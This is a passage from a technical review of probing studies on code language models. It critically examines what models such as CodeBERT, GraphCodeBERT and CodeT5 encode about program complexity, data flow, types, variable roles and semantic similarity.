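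The `long` example has the opposite problem. The edit doesn't change the result for any n below 2,147,483,647, but a corruption label would put the two versions in different classes.

### INSPECT's scores

For INSPECT, Karmakar and Robbes probed eight code models and BERT, again using a balanced set of 10,000 Java methods for each task. The last column below is BERT's gain over chance divided by the best code model's gain over chance.

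| Task | Chance (%) | BERT (%) | Best code model (%) | Share of the gain that BERT matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled types | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 | 87% |
| Compatible keyword swaps | 50 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 77% |
| Switched identifiers | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 | 22% |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 83% |

On misspelled types, the code models' lead over BERT shrank from 10.4 points in the pilot to 6.0. The exception in this table is switched identifiers, where BERT was barely better than guessing and the best code model led it by more than 16 points. On that test, training on code clearly gave the models something that training on English did not.

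It's less clear what in the embeddings reveals the corruption. Models of this kind learn by predicting hidden tokens, and a network that does this well can represent an unlikely identifier differently from a likely one without tracking scope or values. CodeBERT was also trained to tell original tokens from plausible replacements, which is very close to the probing task. It would help to test switches that break compilation separately from those that compile but change the result, because a model that tracks values should do well on both.

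The 3.5-point lead on compatible keywords may partly reflect selection, because each code-model figure is the best of eight, whereas BERT's is from a single model. If the test set held 2,000 methods, a score of around 61% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The best of eight models with no true advantage over BERT would then lead it by up to about 1.5 points on average. The code models therefore probably have a small real advantage on this corruption, which is the one most likely to produce code that still runs.

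### Cyclomatic complexity

Cyclomatic complexity counts the linearly independent paths through a piece of code. Draw each step of the program as a node and each possible move between steps as an edge. For a single method with $E$ edges and $N$ nodes, the complexity is

$$M = E - N + 2$$

`sumTo` has four nodes (set up, test the loop condition, run the body, return) and four edges, so its complexity is 2. The usual shortcut is to add 1 to the number of decision points, such as loops and conditions. The pilot's labels ran from 0 to 9, so its measuring tool evidently didn't add the 1.

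This label can be computed almost entirely from the text, although Karmakar and Robbes expected it to be hard to predict from a sequence of tokens. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), which describes a detector for AI-written code, computes it by using language-independent text patterns to count conditionals, loops, logical operators and exception handling. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats it as a syntactic metric.

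Cyclomatic complexity is also a poor stand-in for behaviour. A method that returns `n * (n + 1) / 2` has a complexity of 1 and `sumTo` has 2, although they return the same result for every n from 0 until the multiplication overflows. Changing `<=` to `<` in `sumTo` changes the sum but leaves the complexity at 2. Complexity doesn't measure how difficult code is for a model either. *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that language models can perform very differently on snippets with identical complexity.

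The best probe in INSPECT may have reached only 39.5% partly because of the scoring. Accuracy over ten classes treats a guess of 6 for a method with complexity 7 as no better than a guess of 0. The probe may also have been estimating complexity from length, since longer methods tend to contain more branches. That would fit BERT's pilot results, in which it came first on length and second on complexity. Choosing methods of equal length from every complexity class would test this.

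Whether the probe is linear could also matter. The pilot raised the possibility that a nonlinear probe would recover complexity better, and Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) criticise studies that probe code models for assuming that information is encoded linearly. However, a nonlinear probe might do the counting itself rather than recover a count already encoded in the embeddings.

### Why BERT did so well

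In the pilot, Karmakar and Robbes doubted that BERT had competitive knowledge of code. They thought it more likely that the code models had encoded the tested properties less well than expected, and called for better pre-training. They pointed out that BERT's accuracy was not concentrated in particular layers, and that the code models needed fewer examples to recognise misspelled types.

A simpler explanation, that several tasks barely require knowledge of code, covers more of the results. A model that reads the input as text can detect length, spelling and the number of times `if` appears. If weak code models were the main reason for BERT's strong showing, BERT should also have been close behind them on switched identifiers, but it fell nearly to chance. The authors' explanation is more convincing for compatible keywords, where knowledge of Java ought to help but gave the code models little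 advantage.

The pilot compares its probes only with guessing and BERT, but a baseline without a neural network would settle much of this. A classifier that counted words, or looked for unusual pairs of neighbouring tokens, would probably do extremely well on misspelled types and complexity, and its score on switched identifiers would be far more informative than BERT's. Summaries of the pilot tend to leave out this problem. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024), which applies probing to smaller, syntax-based models, says the findings show that the models "can indeed capture the syntactic and semantic layers of code", although the evidence for the semantic part was misspelled type names.

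Karmakar and Robbes acknowledged that the pilot was preliminary. They wrote that each kind of code property needed more tasks, and they planned to add other models and programming languages. INSPECT added tasks and models but still covered only Java.

### The same labels on larger models

Later studies of larger models have reused individual labels from this line of work, but not the suite itself. *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) probed BERT-large and Gemma, a two-billion-parameter language model, for complexity in C and C++ code. The paper argues that predicting complexity requires models "to deeply understand and analyze the code", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that complexity can be counted by matching text patterns. The probes it calls "linear" are small multilayer networks.

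Their results on depth are more useful. In BERT-large, the probes for complexity did best around layer 15 of 24. For Gemma, they looked for the layer with the best overall accuracy on complexity and a second measure based on the variety of operands. They kept only 5 of its 18 layers, and after fine-tuning, the shortened model detected vulnerabilities with no loss of precision. So these structural measures were available in Gemma's early layers, as one might expect of properties close to the text.

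*TypeProbe* (2026) is closer to what the misspelling task was meant to test. It probes SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion) for types themselves, so a list of 29 misspellings would not help. The tests cover Java and Python and include adversarial sets.

Weissberg and colleagues studied metrics like complexity most extensively. They fine-tuned three encoders of 125 million parameters and two generative models of about seven billion, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, to find vulnerable C and C++ functions. They then used linear regression to predict 23 syntactic metrics from each model's next-to-last layer, and most were recoverable. For the number of nodes in the syntax tree, the regression explained 91% of the variance with UniXcoder, one of the small encoders, and 80% with CodeGen 2.5. Predicting a quantity on a continuous scale avoids the pilot's all-or-nothing scoring,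 but because the models were fine-tuned, the results don't describe them as originally trained.

They also checked whether the models used this information. For each function, they applied the preceding and following changes from the project's history and compared the shift in the metrics with the shift in the model's prediction. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variance in UniXcoder's shifts and close to none for the two larger models. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models relied on other simple features, because they were no better at finding vulnerabilities. UniXcoder had the highest F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) at 20.7%. A classifier given only the 23 metrics scored 20.3%.

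## Recovering variable use, data flow and types

Static analysis can establish where a variable is in scope, which assignment supplied its value and, often, what type it has. These facts relate one part of a program to another, so a probe can't predict them from a list of odd-looking tokens, whereas it could do so for the misspelled types in INSPECT. But they are still facts about the text, and some are much more informative about behaviour than others.

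### Scope, data flow and misused variables

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, designed eight probing tasks, each with its own baseline. They trained linear probes on every layer of six small models, including BERT, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Three of the tasks concern how a program uses its variables, and another uses verdicts from a programming contest.

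The undeclared-variable task uses Java functions with an extra line that prints one of the function's variables, inserted at a random point after the variable's declaration. In `sumTo`, for example, printing `i` is valid inside the loop but an error after it. The probe receives the vector of the inserted name and predicts whether the variable is in scope.

In the data-flow task, the probe receives the vectors of two tokens and predicts whether one gets its value from the other ("comes from"), whether the program calculates one using the other ("computed from"), or neither. In the misuse task, a name is replaced with another from the same function, for example changing `total += i` to `total += n`.

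| Task | Baseline | Error of CodeT5-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variable | always "declared" | 1.4 |
| Data-flow edge | the most common answer for that pair of tokens | 16.1 |
| Misused variable | word counts | 4.6 |
| Right or wrong contest solution | word counts | 22.8 |

CodeT5-base is a 220-million-parameter model from 2021 with an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which generates text. The errors are for the encoder.

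On the three variable tasks, the code models beat both the baselines and BERT, so training on code clearly helped. However, a short script that counted the braces between the declaration and the inserted line would also get nearly every case right, so the 1.4% error rate is less impressive than it looks. Some models had also been pre-trained on similar tasks. GraphCodeBERT, which did best on data-flow edges, had learned to predict them during pre-training, and CodeT5 had been trained to tag identifiers and recover hidden variable names.

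The results also depended on whether the vectors came from the encoder or the decoder. Probes on CodeT5's decoder got 17.6% of the misuse cases and 23.0% of the data-flow pairs wrong. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the encoder's vectors hold more information because the decoder depends on them.

### Right and wrong solutions to one problem

The contest task is the only one of the four whose label depends on the program's output. Troshin and Chirkova collected 934 Python submissions to one Codeforces problem, which amounts to checking whether every character in a string has an identical neighbour. Codeforces had accepted 550 and rejected 384 for a wrong answer. The probe had to classify each program as accepted or rejected using the average of its hidden states.

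The code models' vectors added little beyond what word counts provide. CodeT5-base had an error of 22.8%, compared with 41% for always guessing "accepted", but a classifier that only counted words came close to every pre-trained model, and BERT did about as well as the code models. Word counts can work here because wrong approaches may have their own vocabulary. For example, a program that tallies letters instead of comparing neighbours might call `count`.

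The sample is also too small to rank the models. Scores are averaged over about 700 programs, so an error of 22.8% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the CodeT5 and PLBART encoders all have errors between 22.5% and 24.6%. Even if one model had clearly done better, the result would have applied to only one easy problem.

Troshin and Chirkova conclude that code models lack a deeper semantic understanding, but this task can't support a conclusion that strong. Each probe had only about 700 training programs and used vectors averaged over all tokens, so a poor result is weak evidence that the information is missing.

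To see what the probes depended on, they also masked parts of the code given to BERT and PLBART, a 140-million-parameter code model. In separate runs they replaced identifiers with placeholders such as `var1`, hid the language's keywords, or hid the punctuation. Hiding punctuation hurt performance most in every task except predicting a variable's name, and it brought PLBART down to roughly BERT's level or below. Hiding keywords had little effect. Renaming identifiers also had little effect, except in the naming task.

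Braces determine scope in Java, and the hidden punctuation also included operators such as `<`. Without them, the text no longer determines what the program does, so any predictor should get worse, and the drop in performance doesn't prove that the models rely on trivial features. The small effect of renaming is more informative, because it means that PLBART's results on scope and data flow did not depend much on the particular names.

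### Three graphs of a five-line program

Program analysis commonly represents a program as a graph of its statements. Take this Python program:

```python
a = int(input())    # 1
print("start")      # 2
if a > 10:          # 3
    a = a - 10      # 4
print(a)            # 5
```

| Graph | An edge from X to Y means | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Y can run immediately after X | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 3→5, 4→5 |
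| Control dependence | X decides whether Y runs | 3→4 |
| Data dependence | Y may use a value that X assigned | 1→3, 1→4, 1→5, 4→5 |

Line 5 runs whether or not the condition in line 3 is true, so it has no control dependence on line 3. It has two data-dependence edges because the value it prints comes from line 4 for inputs above 10 and from line 1 otherwise.

These graphs only partly determine a program's behaviour. If line 4 becomes `a = a + 10`, all three graphs stay the same, but every input above 10 produces a different output. Replacing lines 3 to 5 with `print(a - 10 if a > 10 else a)` preserves the output but removes most of the edges. A probe could therefore recover every edge without detecting that a mutation had broken the program. Unlike a word count, though, the graphs don't change when someone renames `a`.

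Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, tried to recover all three graphs from hidden states. They extracted the graphs from Java and C/C++ programs with Joern, a static analysis tool. A small trainable attention layer reduced each statement's hidden states to one vector, and a multilayer network predicted from each pair of vectors whether an edge joined the two statements. The final version of the study covers four small models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5) and three larger ones (CodeT5+ with 770 million parameters, CodeLlama with 7 billion and StarCoder with 15 billion). They scored the probes by Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

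Control dependence was the easiest graph to recover, followed by data dependence and then control flow. CodeBERT exceeded 0.6 on both kinds of dependence, although its pre-training included no data-flow information. CodeT5 did best on both kinds of dependence, and GraphCodeBERT was slightly ahead on control flow. The three larger models had no general advantage, and their early layers gave better results than their late ones.

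Ma and colleagues treat the poor scores on control flow as a sign that the models have trouble representing execution, since the control-flow graph approximates the order in which statements run. A simpler explanation is that dependence between statements tends to be visible in their text. Lines 1 and 5 share a variable, and line 3 starts with `if`, whereas lines 1 and 2 are joined by control flow but have only their position in common. A baseline that checked for shared variable names would show how much of the data-dependence score those names account for, but the study compares its models only with each other and with their own input layers.

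A probe this powerful may also have computed some of the relations itself. Ma and colleagues accept that a low score doesn't prove a property is missing, and suggest that the larger models have learned the graphs but encode them less visibly. That may be true, but their results would look the same if those models had learned less.

### Relations between keywords and variables

Averages over all token pairs can hide a relation that a model consistently fails to encode. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) therefore separated syntactic tokens (keywords, operators, brackets) from identifiers in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They examined models of 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python functions. They report that the models encode relations within each group but not relations between the groups, such as the link between `if` and the variable in its condition.

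Some of the evidence comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each token's vector draws on every other token. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Earlier studies usually ignored weights below 0.3, but Anand and colleagues point out that this discards more than 99.5% of them. The heads that looked best under this rule often just attended to the next token. Because neighbouring tokens on a line are always syntactically related, precision was high even though most relations went uncounted.

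With the threshold lowered to 0.05 and the heads chosen to best balance precision against the share of relations found, attention covered 30–40% of the syntactic relations and around half of the data-flow relations. Turning the attention pattern into the program's syntax graph required 1.5 to 2 times as many added or removed links per token when the graph included links between keywords and identifiers, so the attention patterns mostly lacked those links. However, this analysis looks at heads one by one, and several heads together might cover a relation that none covers alone.

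Anand and colleagues also object to linear probes. Instead of training a classifier, they used DirectProbe, which groups the training vectors into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label, then gives each test vector the label of the nearest cluster. If one cluster per label is enough, linear boundaries can separate the labels. They usually found about twice as many clusters as labels and concluded that the models encode these relations nonlinearly.

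Their own results are more mixed. When they predicted the distance between a keyword and an identifier in the syntax tree, four of the eight models listed for the last layer needed exactly five clusters for the five possible distances. Troshin and Chirkova had also tried a nonlinear probe, which did clearly better than the linear one on data-flow edges but about the same on everything else. The objection seems right for data flow but unproven in general.

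The claim that keyword–identifier relations are missing also looks too strong for hidden states, where these relations are probably weaker but still present. Tree distance depends on the kind of expression. For example, `if` is two steps from `x` in `if x:` and three steps in `if x == y:`. For GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy on pairs of a keyword and any other token fell from 84% at distance 2 to 57% at distance 6. For pairs of a keyword and an identifier, it fell from 79% to 49%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing. When the task was only to predict whether the two tokens belonged to the same small piece of syntax, GraphCodeBERT's results for the two sets of pairs differed by one point.

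Anand and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models and models with billions of parameters encoded these relations worse than small pre-trained ones. They suggest that a fundamental limitation of the transformer, the architecture all these models share, could be the cause. Members of the same group followed this up in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which used DirectProbe to compare a transformer with a state-space model of similar size trained on the same amount of data. State-space models replace attention with learned filters that run along the sequence. The state-space model captured syntax better and retained data-flow relations in its deeper layers, where the transformer's results deteriorated. But after fine-tuning on type inference, the state-space model lost much of what it had captured about syntax, while the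 transformer improved on relations between nearby tokens.

### Types

A variable's type limits what a program can do with it, and in untyped Python the type often has to be inferred from how the program uses the variable. *TypeProbe*, from July 2026, tests this with generated programs in three sets of 90,000 each: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. Every program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of the function's name missing. In one Python example, `f_a` returns `x + 1` and `f_b` returns `len(xs)`. The program sets `n` to 30328 and passes it to the function with the incomplete name, which must be `f_a` because `f_b` can't take a number.

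Linear probes take the hidden state at the gap as input, one layer at a time, and predict which function belongs there, the type of the argument and the type of the result. The eight possible types are strings, booleans, two kinds of number, and lists of each. In another test set, the names contradict the types, so a variable holding a number may have a name that labels it a string.

The control task assigns random labels to individual tokens. Because names and values differ from program to program, the probe can memorise almost nothing, and the control scores stay near chance. Selectivity here is therefore roughly accuracy minus chance, with a maximum of about 50 points for the function and 87.5 for the types. The table shows selectivity for SantaCoder, then CodeLlama. Each probe was trained on the set named in its column, except in the last column, where the probe from the previous column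 is reused.

| Predicted | Java | Annotated Python | Untyped Python | Untyped Python, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | 87 / 87 | 86 / 86 | 85 / 84 | 76 / 61 |
| Result type | 83 / 91 | 79 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 32 / 32 |
| Missing function | 47 / 50 | 43 / 47 | 4 / 12 | 1 / 4 |

(The 91 is possible only because that control probe did worse than chance.)

The argument's type was easy to decode even without annotations, and misleading names made this only moderately harder. But the assigned value often reveals the type, as in `n = 30328`. Choosing the function in untyped Python is a better test, because what each function accepts has to be inferred from code such as `x + 1` or `len(xs)`. On that task, the probes did little better than guessing.

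In untyped Python, the probes' scores for the result type correspond to an accuracy of 52–57%. A predictor that knew what each of the two functions returns, but not which one the program calls, would score about 56% if the two return types were independent and evenly spread. So these results don't necessarily show that the hidden states combine a function with its argument. With type annotations, the probes scored far above 56%.

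Probes trained on untyped Python also worked to some extent on Java, where their selectivity for argument type was 73 in SantaCoder and 47 in CodeLlama. This suggests that the models represent types in partly the same way in both languages, although numbers and quoted strings also look alike in both.

*TypeProbe* never changes a hidden state, so it does not show whether the models use any of this information. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) changed hidden states in two StarCoderBase models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They removed one type annotation from a real Python or TypeScript file and asked the model to fill it in. When the model predicted the type correctly, they edited the code without changing its behaviour until the prediction was wrong. In one file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction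 from the correct `dict` to `Repository`.

For each layer $\ell$, they then averaged the difference between the last token's hidden state before the edits, $h_\ell(x_i^+)$, and after them, $h_\ell(x_i^-)$:

$$t_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right)$$

They added $t_\ell$ to the hidden state in five adjacent layers while the model processed edited programs from other files, all of which it had previously got wrong. In the smaller model, this corrected 90% of the Python cases where they had renamed types, against 10% for a random vector. Vectors computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the same cases. Where they had renamed only variables, $t_\ell$ corrected 24% and the random vector 17%.

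Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a general mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits keep it from activating. The result for renamed types supports this, especially since the vector is an average over many types and so can't simply be supplying the answer. The result for renamed variables fits less well. If the models could infer a type from how the program uses a variable, activating the mechanism should have helped there too. More likely, the models had been getting much of the information from the variable names.

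### What a variable is for

A variable's type and data-flow edges give little indication of its purpose. In a loop, `total += x` and `i += 1` both add to a number, but the first accumulates data and the second counts steps. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven variable roles from research on how people understand programs. For example, a stepper moves through predictable values, a gatherer accumulates contributions, and a most-wanted holder keeps the best value found so far. Static analysis rules assigned these roles to variables in 126,926 files in five languages.

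A variable's role is closer to behaviour than a single data-flow edge is, because it describes how the variable's value changes over a run. But roles don't determine whether two functions are equivalent. A function that returns the smallest item and one that returns the largest both use a most-wanted holder, and two equivalent functions can use variables with different roles.

Vasson and colleagues probed five generative models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They paired each variable that had a given role with a similar variable that did not. Linear probes reached an average AUC of about 0.91 in every model. When the researchers gave the variables in a subset of the pairs neutral names, the probes' AUC was still 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.72 for a classifier that used only the text of the code. The text classifier did almost as well as the probes on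 some roles. For most-wanted holders, its average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes and 0.50 for guessing.

They then edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81–88% of 1,698 pairs, compared with 75% for the text classifier. But the change in score was usually too small to change the probes' yes-or-no answer, and they still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. The probes probably relied heavily on the rest of the code, which still looked like code in which a variable has that role.

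Probe accuracy depended heavily on which hidden state was probed. In `min = x`, the name `min` comes before the value, so a generative model's hidden state for `min` can't reflect what the program assigns to it. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted another mention of the variable after the statement and probed that. At one of the layers they tested, probes on the inserted name ranked the original above the edited version in 86–92% of pairs, compared with 50–59% for probes on the name in its original place.

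They also tried to change the roles in code that Gemma models were writing by adding a direction associated with a role to the hidden states. In one example they selected, this turned a function that just returned 0 into a search that passed all three tests. Across short Python exercises, the intervention often changed which roles appeared but frequently broke the program. When they counted only changes that came with passing tests, the chosen directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

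## Comparing distances between programs

Code search and clone detection compare vectors without a probe, so looking at which programs lie close together is a more direct test for these uses. Two early studies did this with CodeBERT and reached opposite conclusions. *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis* (Naik, Patil and colleagues, 2022) concluded that pre-training had taught the model the form of code but not its meaning. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (Ahmed, Yu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the model had learned what code computes.

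### Representational similarity analysis

Naik and colleagues borrowed their method from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, but no number in a brain scan corresponds to a particular number in a model's vector. So they compared the distances between responses within each system. For example, if the responses to a face and a house differ more than the responses to two faces, in both the brain and the model, then the two are similar in that respect, whatever their dimensions mean.

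The same trick works for code and English. Take $N$ programs, each with a vector $C_i$ for its code and a vector $S_i$ for a description of its task. Compute all the distances within each set:

$$G_C(i,j) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_j) \qquad G_S(i,j) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(S_i, S_j)$$

The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances:

$$RS = \rho(G_C, G_S)$$

Each list has $m = N(N-1)/2$ entries, one per pair of programs. Naik and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation for $\rho$, which depends only on the order of the distances. If $d_k$ is the difference between pair $k$'s ranks in the two lists, and there are no ties, then

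$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

A score of 1 means that both lists have the same order, and a score near 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

Here is an invented example with four programs. A adds the numbers from 1 to n with a loop, and B adds their squares with a one-line formula. C reverses a string in one line, and D counts a string's vowels with a loop.

| Pair | Description distance | Rank | Code distance | Rank | $d_k^2$ |
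|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.003 | 3 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.30 | 2 | 0.004 | 4 | 4 |
| A, D | 0.60 | 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 4 |
| B, D | 0.70 | 4 | 0.005 | 5 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.80 | 5 | 0.006 | 6 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.90 | 6 | 0.002 | 2 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 30, so $\rho = 1 - 180/210 = 0.14$. The descriptions group the programs by task, while the code vectors put the two loops together and the two one-liners together. If training moved B and C to the far end of the code list and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 0.83. The code distances are a hundred times smaller than the description distances, but this does not affect the score.

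The information can be present even when the score is low. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that a classifier can separate two classes under many arrangements of the points. In the example, a linear probe could still separate the number tasks from the string tasks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that the method can mislead when some features dominate a network's vectors.

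### CodeBERT against problem descriptions

Naik and colleagues took 255 problems from CodeNet, IBM's collection of programming problems and submissions. Each problem had a correct and an incorrect solution in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. They translated the problem descriptions into English, then compared the distances between BERT's vectors for the descriptions with the distances between CodeBERT's vectors for the solutions.

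Before fine-tuning, the scores were low in all six languages and at every layer. CodeBERT was then fine-tuned on code search using correct solutions to other problems, with the amount of data doubled at each step. Even the smallest amount clearly raised the scores. The gains were in the deeper layers, with the peak just before the last one.

Naik and colleagues saw the largest gains when they gave CodeBERT each program together with its description and compared the resulting vectors with BERT's vectors for the same descriptions. A model that ignored the program and copied the description would score very well, so this setting can't support a conclusion about code. Scores were up to 500% higher than with code alone, which Naik and colleagues present as a reason to add descriptions to code repositories. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes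 the general problem that similarity among the inputs can make even two random networks look alike.

The same setting also weakens the negative result. Before fine-tuning, CodeBERT scored low even with the description in its input. It almost certainly had enough information about the task, so the low score probably reflects how its vectors are arranged.

With only code as input, the deeper layers' scores still rose after fine-tuning, though less, but they rose just as much for incorrect solutions as for correct ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model was learning surface patterns, and show two Python solutions that differ in one line and print different answers. They may be right, but a model that had learned to recognise tasks perfectly would also improve on both, because a wrong solution has the same description as a correct one and usually attempts the same task.

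Correct solutions scored higher throughout, which Naik and colleagues take as evidence that CodeBERT can robustly tell correct code from incorrect. This claim is too strong, because the score applies to a whole set of programs and can't be used to identify any one of them as wrong. The incorrect submissions may also have been less finished or less conventional, which would make their vectors noisier.

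All the scores were statistically significant, but significance is easy to reach with this many pairs. One solution for each of 255 problems gives 32,385 pairs, and if these were independent, a correlation of 0.011 would pass the usual threshold. They aren't independent, because each program appears in 254 of them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe the common remedy, which is to shuffle the items' labels many times and count how often a shuffle gives a score at least as high as the original.

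Naik and colleagues also don't test how much of the score they could get from word counts or length alone. Harder problems, for example, may have both longer statements and longer solutions.

### Predicting a hidden operator

Ahmed and colleagues edited Java functions from the test set of CodeSearchNet, the dataset used to train CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Most of their study uses the models' predictions. They hid a comparison operator and had the model predict it, which is the kind of task it was pre-trained on. Then they rearranged the code so that a different operator might be needed, and had the model predict the operator again.

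Take this invented line:

```java
if (x == null) { return 0; } else { return x.size(); }
```

A block swap exchanges the two branches, so the correct operator becomes `!=`. An operand swap exchanges the two sides of a comparison, so `a < b` becomes `b > a`. Ahmed and colleagues used 1,425 block swaps and 9,126 operand swaps, and discarded cases where changing the order of evaluation might have side effects. They also repeated the tests after renaming local variables, and repeated the block swaps after moving the condition into a separate true/false variable.

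| Edit | Model | Original right (%) | Edited right (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | RoBERTa (English) | 48.1 | 29.0 | 1.9 |
| Block swap | CodeBERT | 84.6 | 63.7 | 59.0 |
| Block swap | GraphCodeBERT | 88.0 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Block swap, variables renamed | GraphCodeBERT | 88.1 | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Block swap, condition moved | GraphCodeBERT | 77.4 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| Operand swap | RoBERTa (English) | 52.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
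| Operand swap | CodeBERT | 93.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| Operand swap | GraphCodeBERT | 95.3 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Operand swap, variables renamed | GraphCodeBERT | 94.7 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

Random guesses weighted by how common each operator is never exceeded 38% in 1,000 simulations. For block swaps, the last column is the most informative, because a model that always chose the usual operator for a given pair of operands would get one version right and the other wrong. RoBERTa, at 1.9%, seems to have behaved much like this. The code models must have been using the contents of the branches.

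Memorization explains some of the success. When both versions of the condition occurred in the training code, GraphCodeBERT got both right 85.0% of the time. In over half the cases neither version occurred there, and it still got both right 53.1% of the time.

GraphCodeBERT was much less accurate on some operators than others. Swapping the branches of `if (a < b)` requires changing `<` to `>=`, so that the same code still runs when a equals b. After block swaps, the right answer was `<=` or `>=` in 194 cases, and GraphCodeBERT found it in 29 of them (15%), compared with 98% of the `==` answers. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the rarity of `<=` and `>=` in the original conditions. If so, operator frequency still strongly influenced the model, and it failed mostly on the boundary cases where a one-character change alters behaviour.

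The operand swaps are also easier than their totals suggest. About 84% of them involve `==` or `!=`, where swapping the two sides doesn't change the operator. In the remaining cases, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from 84% before the swap to 59% after.

### Equivalent versions and similar-looking ones

For the distance test, Ahmed and colleagues made two versions of each function, both with the branches swapped. One also had its operator changed to match, so it was equivalent to the original. The other kept the old operator, which made it closer to the original as text but changed its behaviour. They measured the straight-line distance from the original to each version, using the final hidden state of the summary token.

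The equivalent version was closer on average. CodeBERT's distances were 0.0000180 to the equivalent version and 0.0000251 to the other, a difference of 28%. GraphCodeBERT's were 0.0000763 and 0.0000909, a difference of 16%. Both differences were significant at the 0.001 level.

The distances are tiny partly because CodeBERT's vectors lie close together in general. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.9988 between CodeBERT's embeddings of vulnerable functions and their benign counterparts. A small difference can be real, but it is useful to a search tool only if it outweighs all the other variation between programs.

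There is also an explanation that doesn't involve equivalence. Keeping the old operator in the example above gives

```java
if (x == null) { return x.size(); } else { return 0; }
```

The broken version crashes whenever `x` is null and looks wrong to anyone who has read much Java, while the equivalent version looks normal. A model that is sensitive to unlikely code, as the corruption tests suggest these models are, would place the broken version further from the original without comparing the programs' behaviour. A fairer test would include changes that alter behaviour but leave the code looking ordinary, such as replacing `<` with `<=`.

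### Why the two studies disagree

The results are compatible because the studies measured different distances. Naik and colleagues only compared solutions to different problems. They used descriptions to stand in for programs' meaning, but a description captures a program's topic better than its exact behaviour. For example, "print the smallest number" and "print the largest number" are nearly the same sentence but describe programs with different outputs. Two contest problems can also have the same solution but unrelated descriptions.

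Ahmed and colleagues compared versions of a single function, so the topic, names and most of the text stayed the same. If the model in the four-program example placed an equivalent copy of A at a distance of 0.00002 from A and a broken copy at 0.00003, it would pass their test, but its score against the descriptions would still be 0.14.

Neither study tested whether two independently written solutions lie closer together than a correct program and a slightly broken copy, which is the test clone detection most needs. Ahmed and colleagues' edits are mild by comparison. Sun and colleagues found that even in current embedding models, rewriting control flow moves the vectors less than other kinds of edit do. Small differences in behaviour also remain a problem. In *ExecRetrieval* (2026), Gemini Embedding 2 placed at least one mutated function closer to the query than the correct one in 66.8% of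 searches.

### Removing the programming language

Solutions in different programming languages differ more in form than any of these edits. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, asked whether one could subtract the language from an embedding and keep the rest. They treat an embedding as a sum,

$$e = e^{s} + e^{a}$$

where $e^{s}$ depends on the programming language and $e^{a}$ is common to all languages.

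The simplest way to estimate $e^{s}$ is to average the embeddings of many programs in one language. Suppose a model gives a Python sorting program the vector (5, 1) and a Python search program (5, −1), while the C versions get (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). By cosine, the Python sort is much closer to the Python search than to the C sort. The averages are (5, 0) for Python and (−5, 0) for C. Subtracting each language's average from its programs gives both sorting programs the vector (0, 1).

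Subtracting an average assumes that the language adds the same vector to every program. A more flexible method finds the directions in which the languages' averages differ and removes each embedding's component along them:

$$e^{a} = e - MM^{\top}e$$

The columns of $M$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. Neither method needs translated programs, and 100 programs per language were enough to improve search.

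Utpala and colleagues applied these methods to five models from 2020 to 2023. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the programming language fell by at least 70%. They then used programs as queries to find translations in other languages. The table shows CodeT5+'s mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position, scaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Programs searched | Original | Average subtracted | Directions removed |
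|---|---|---|---|
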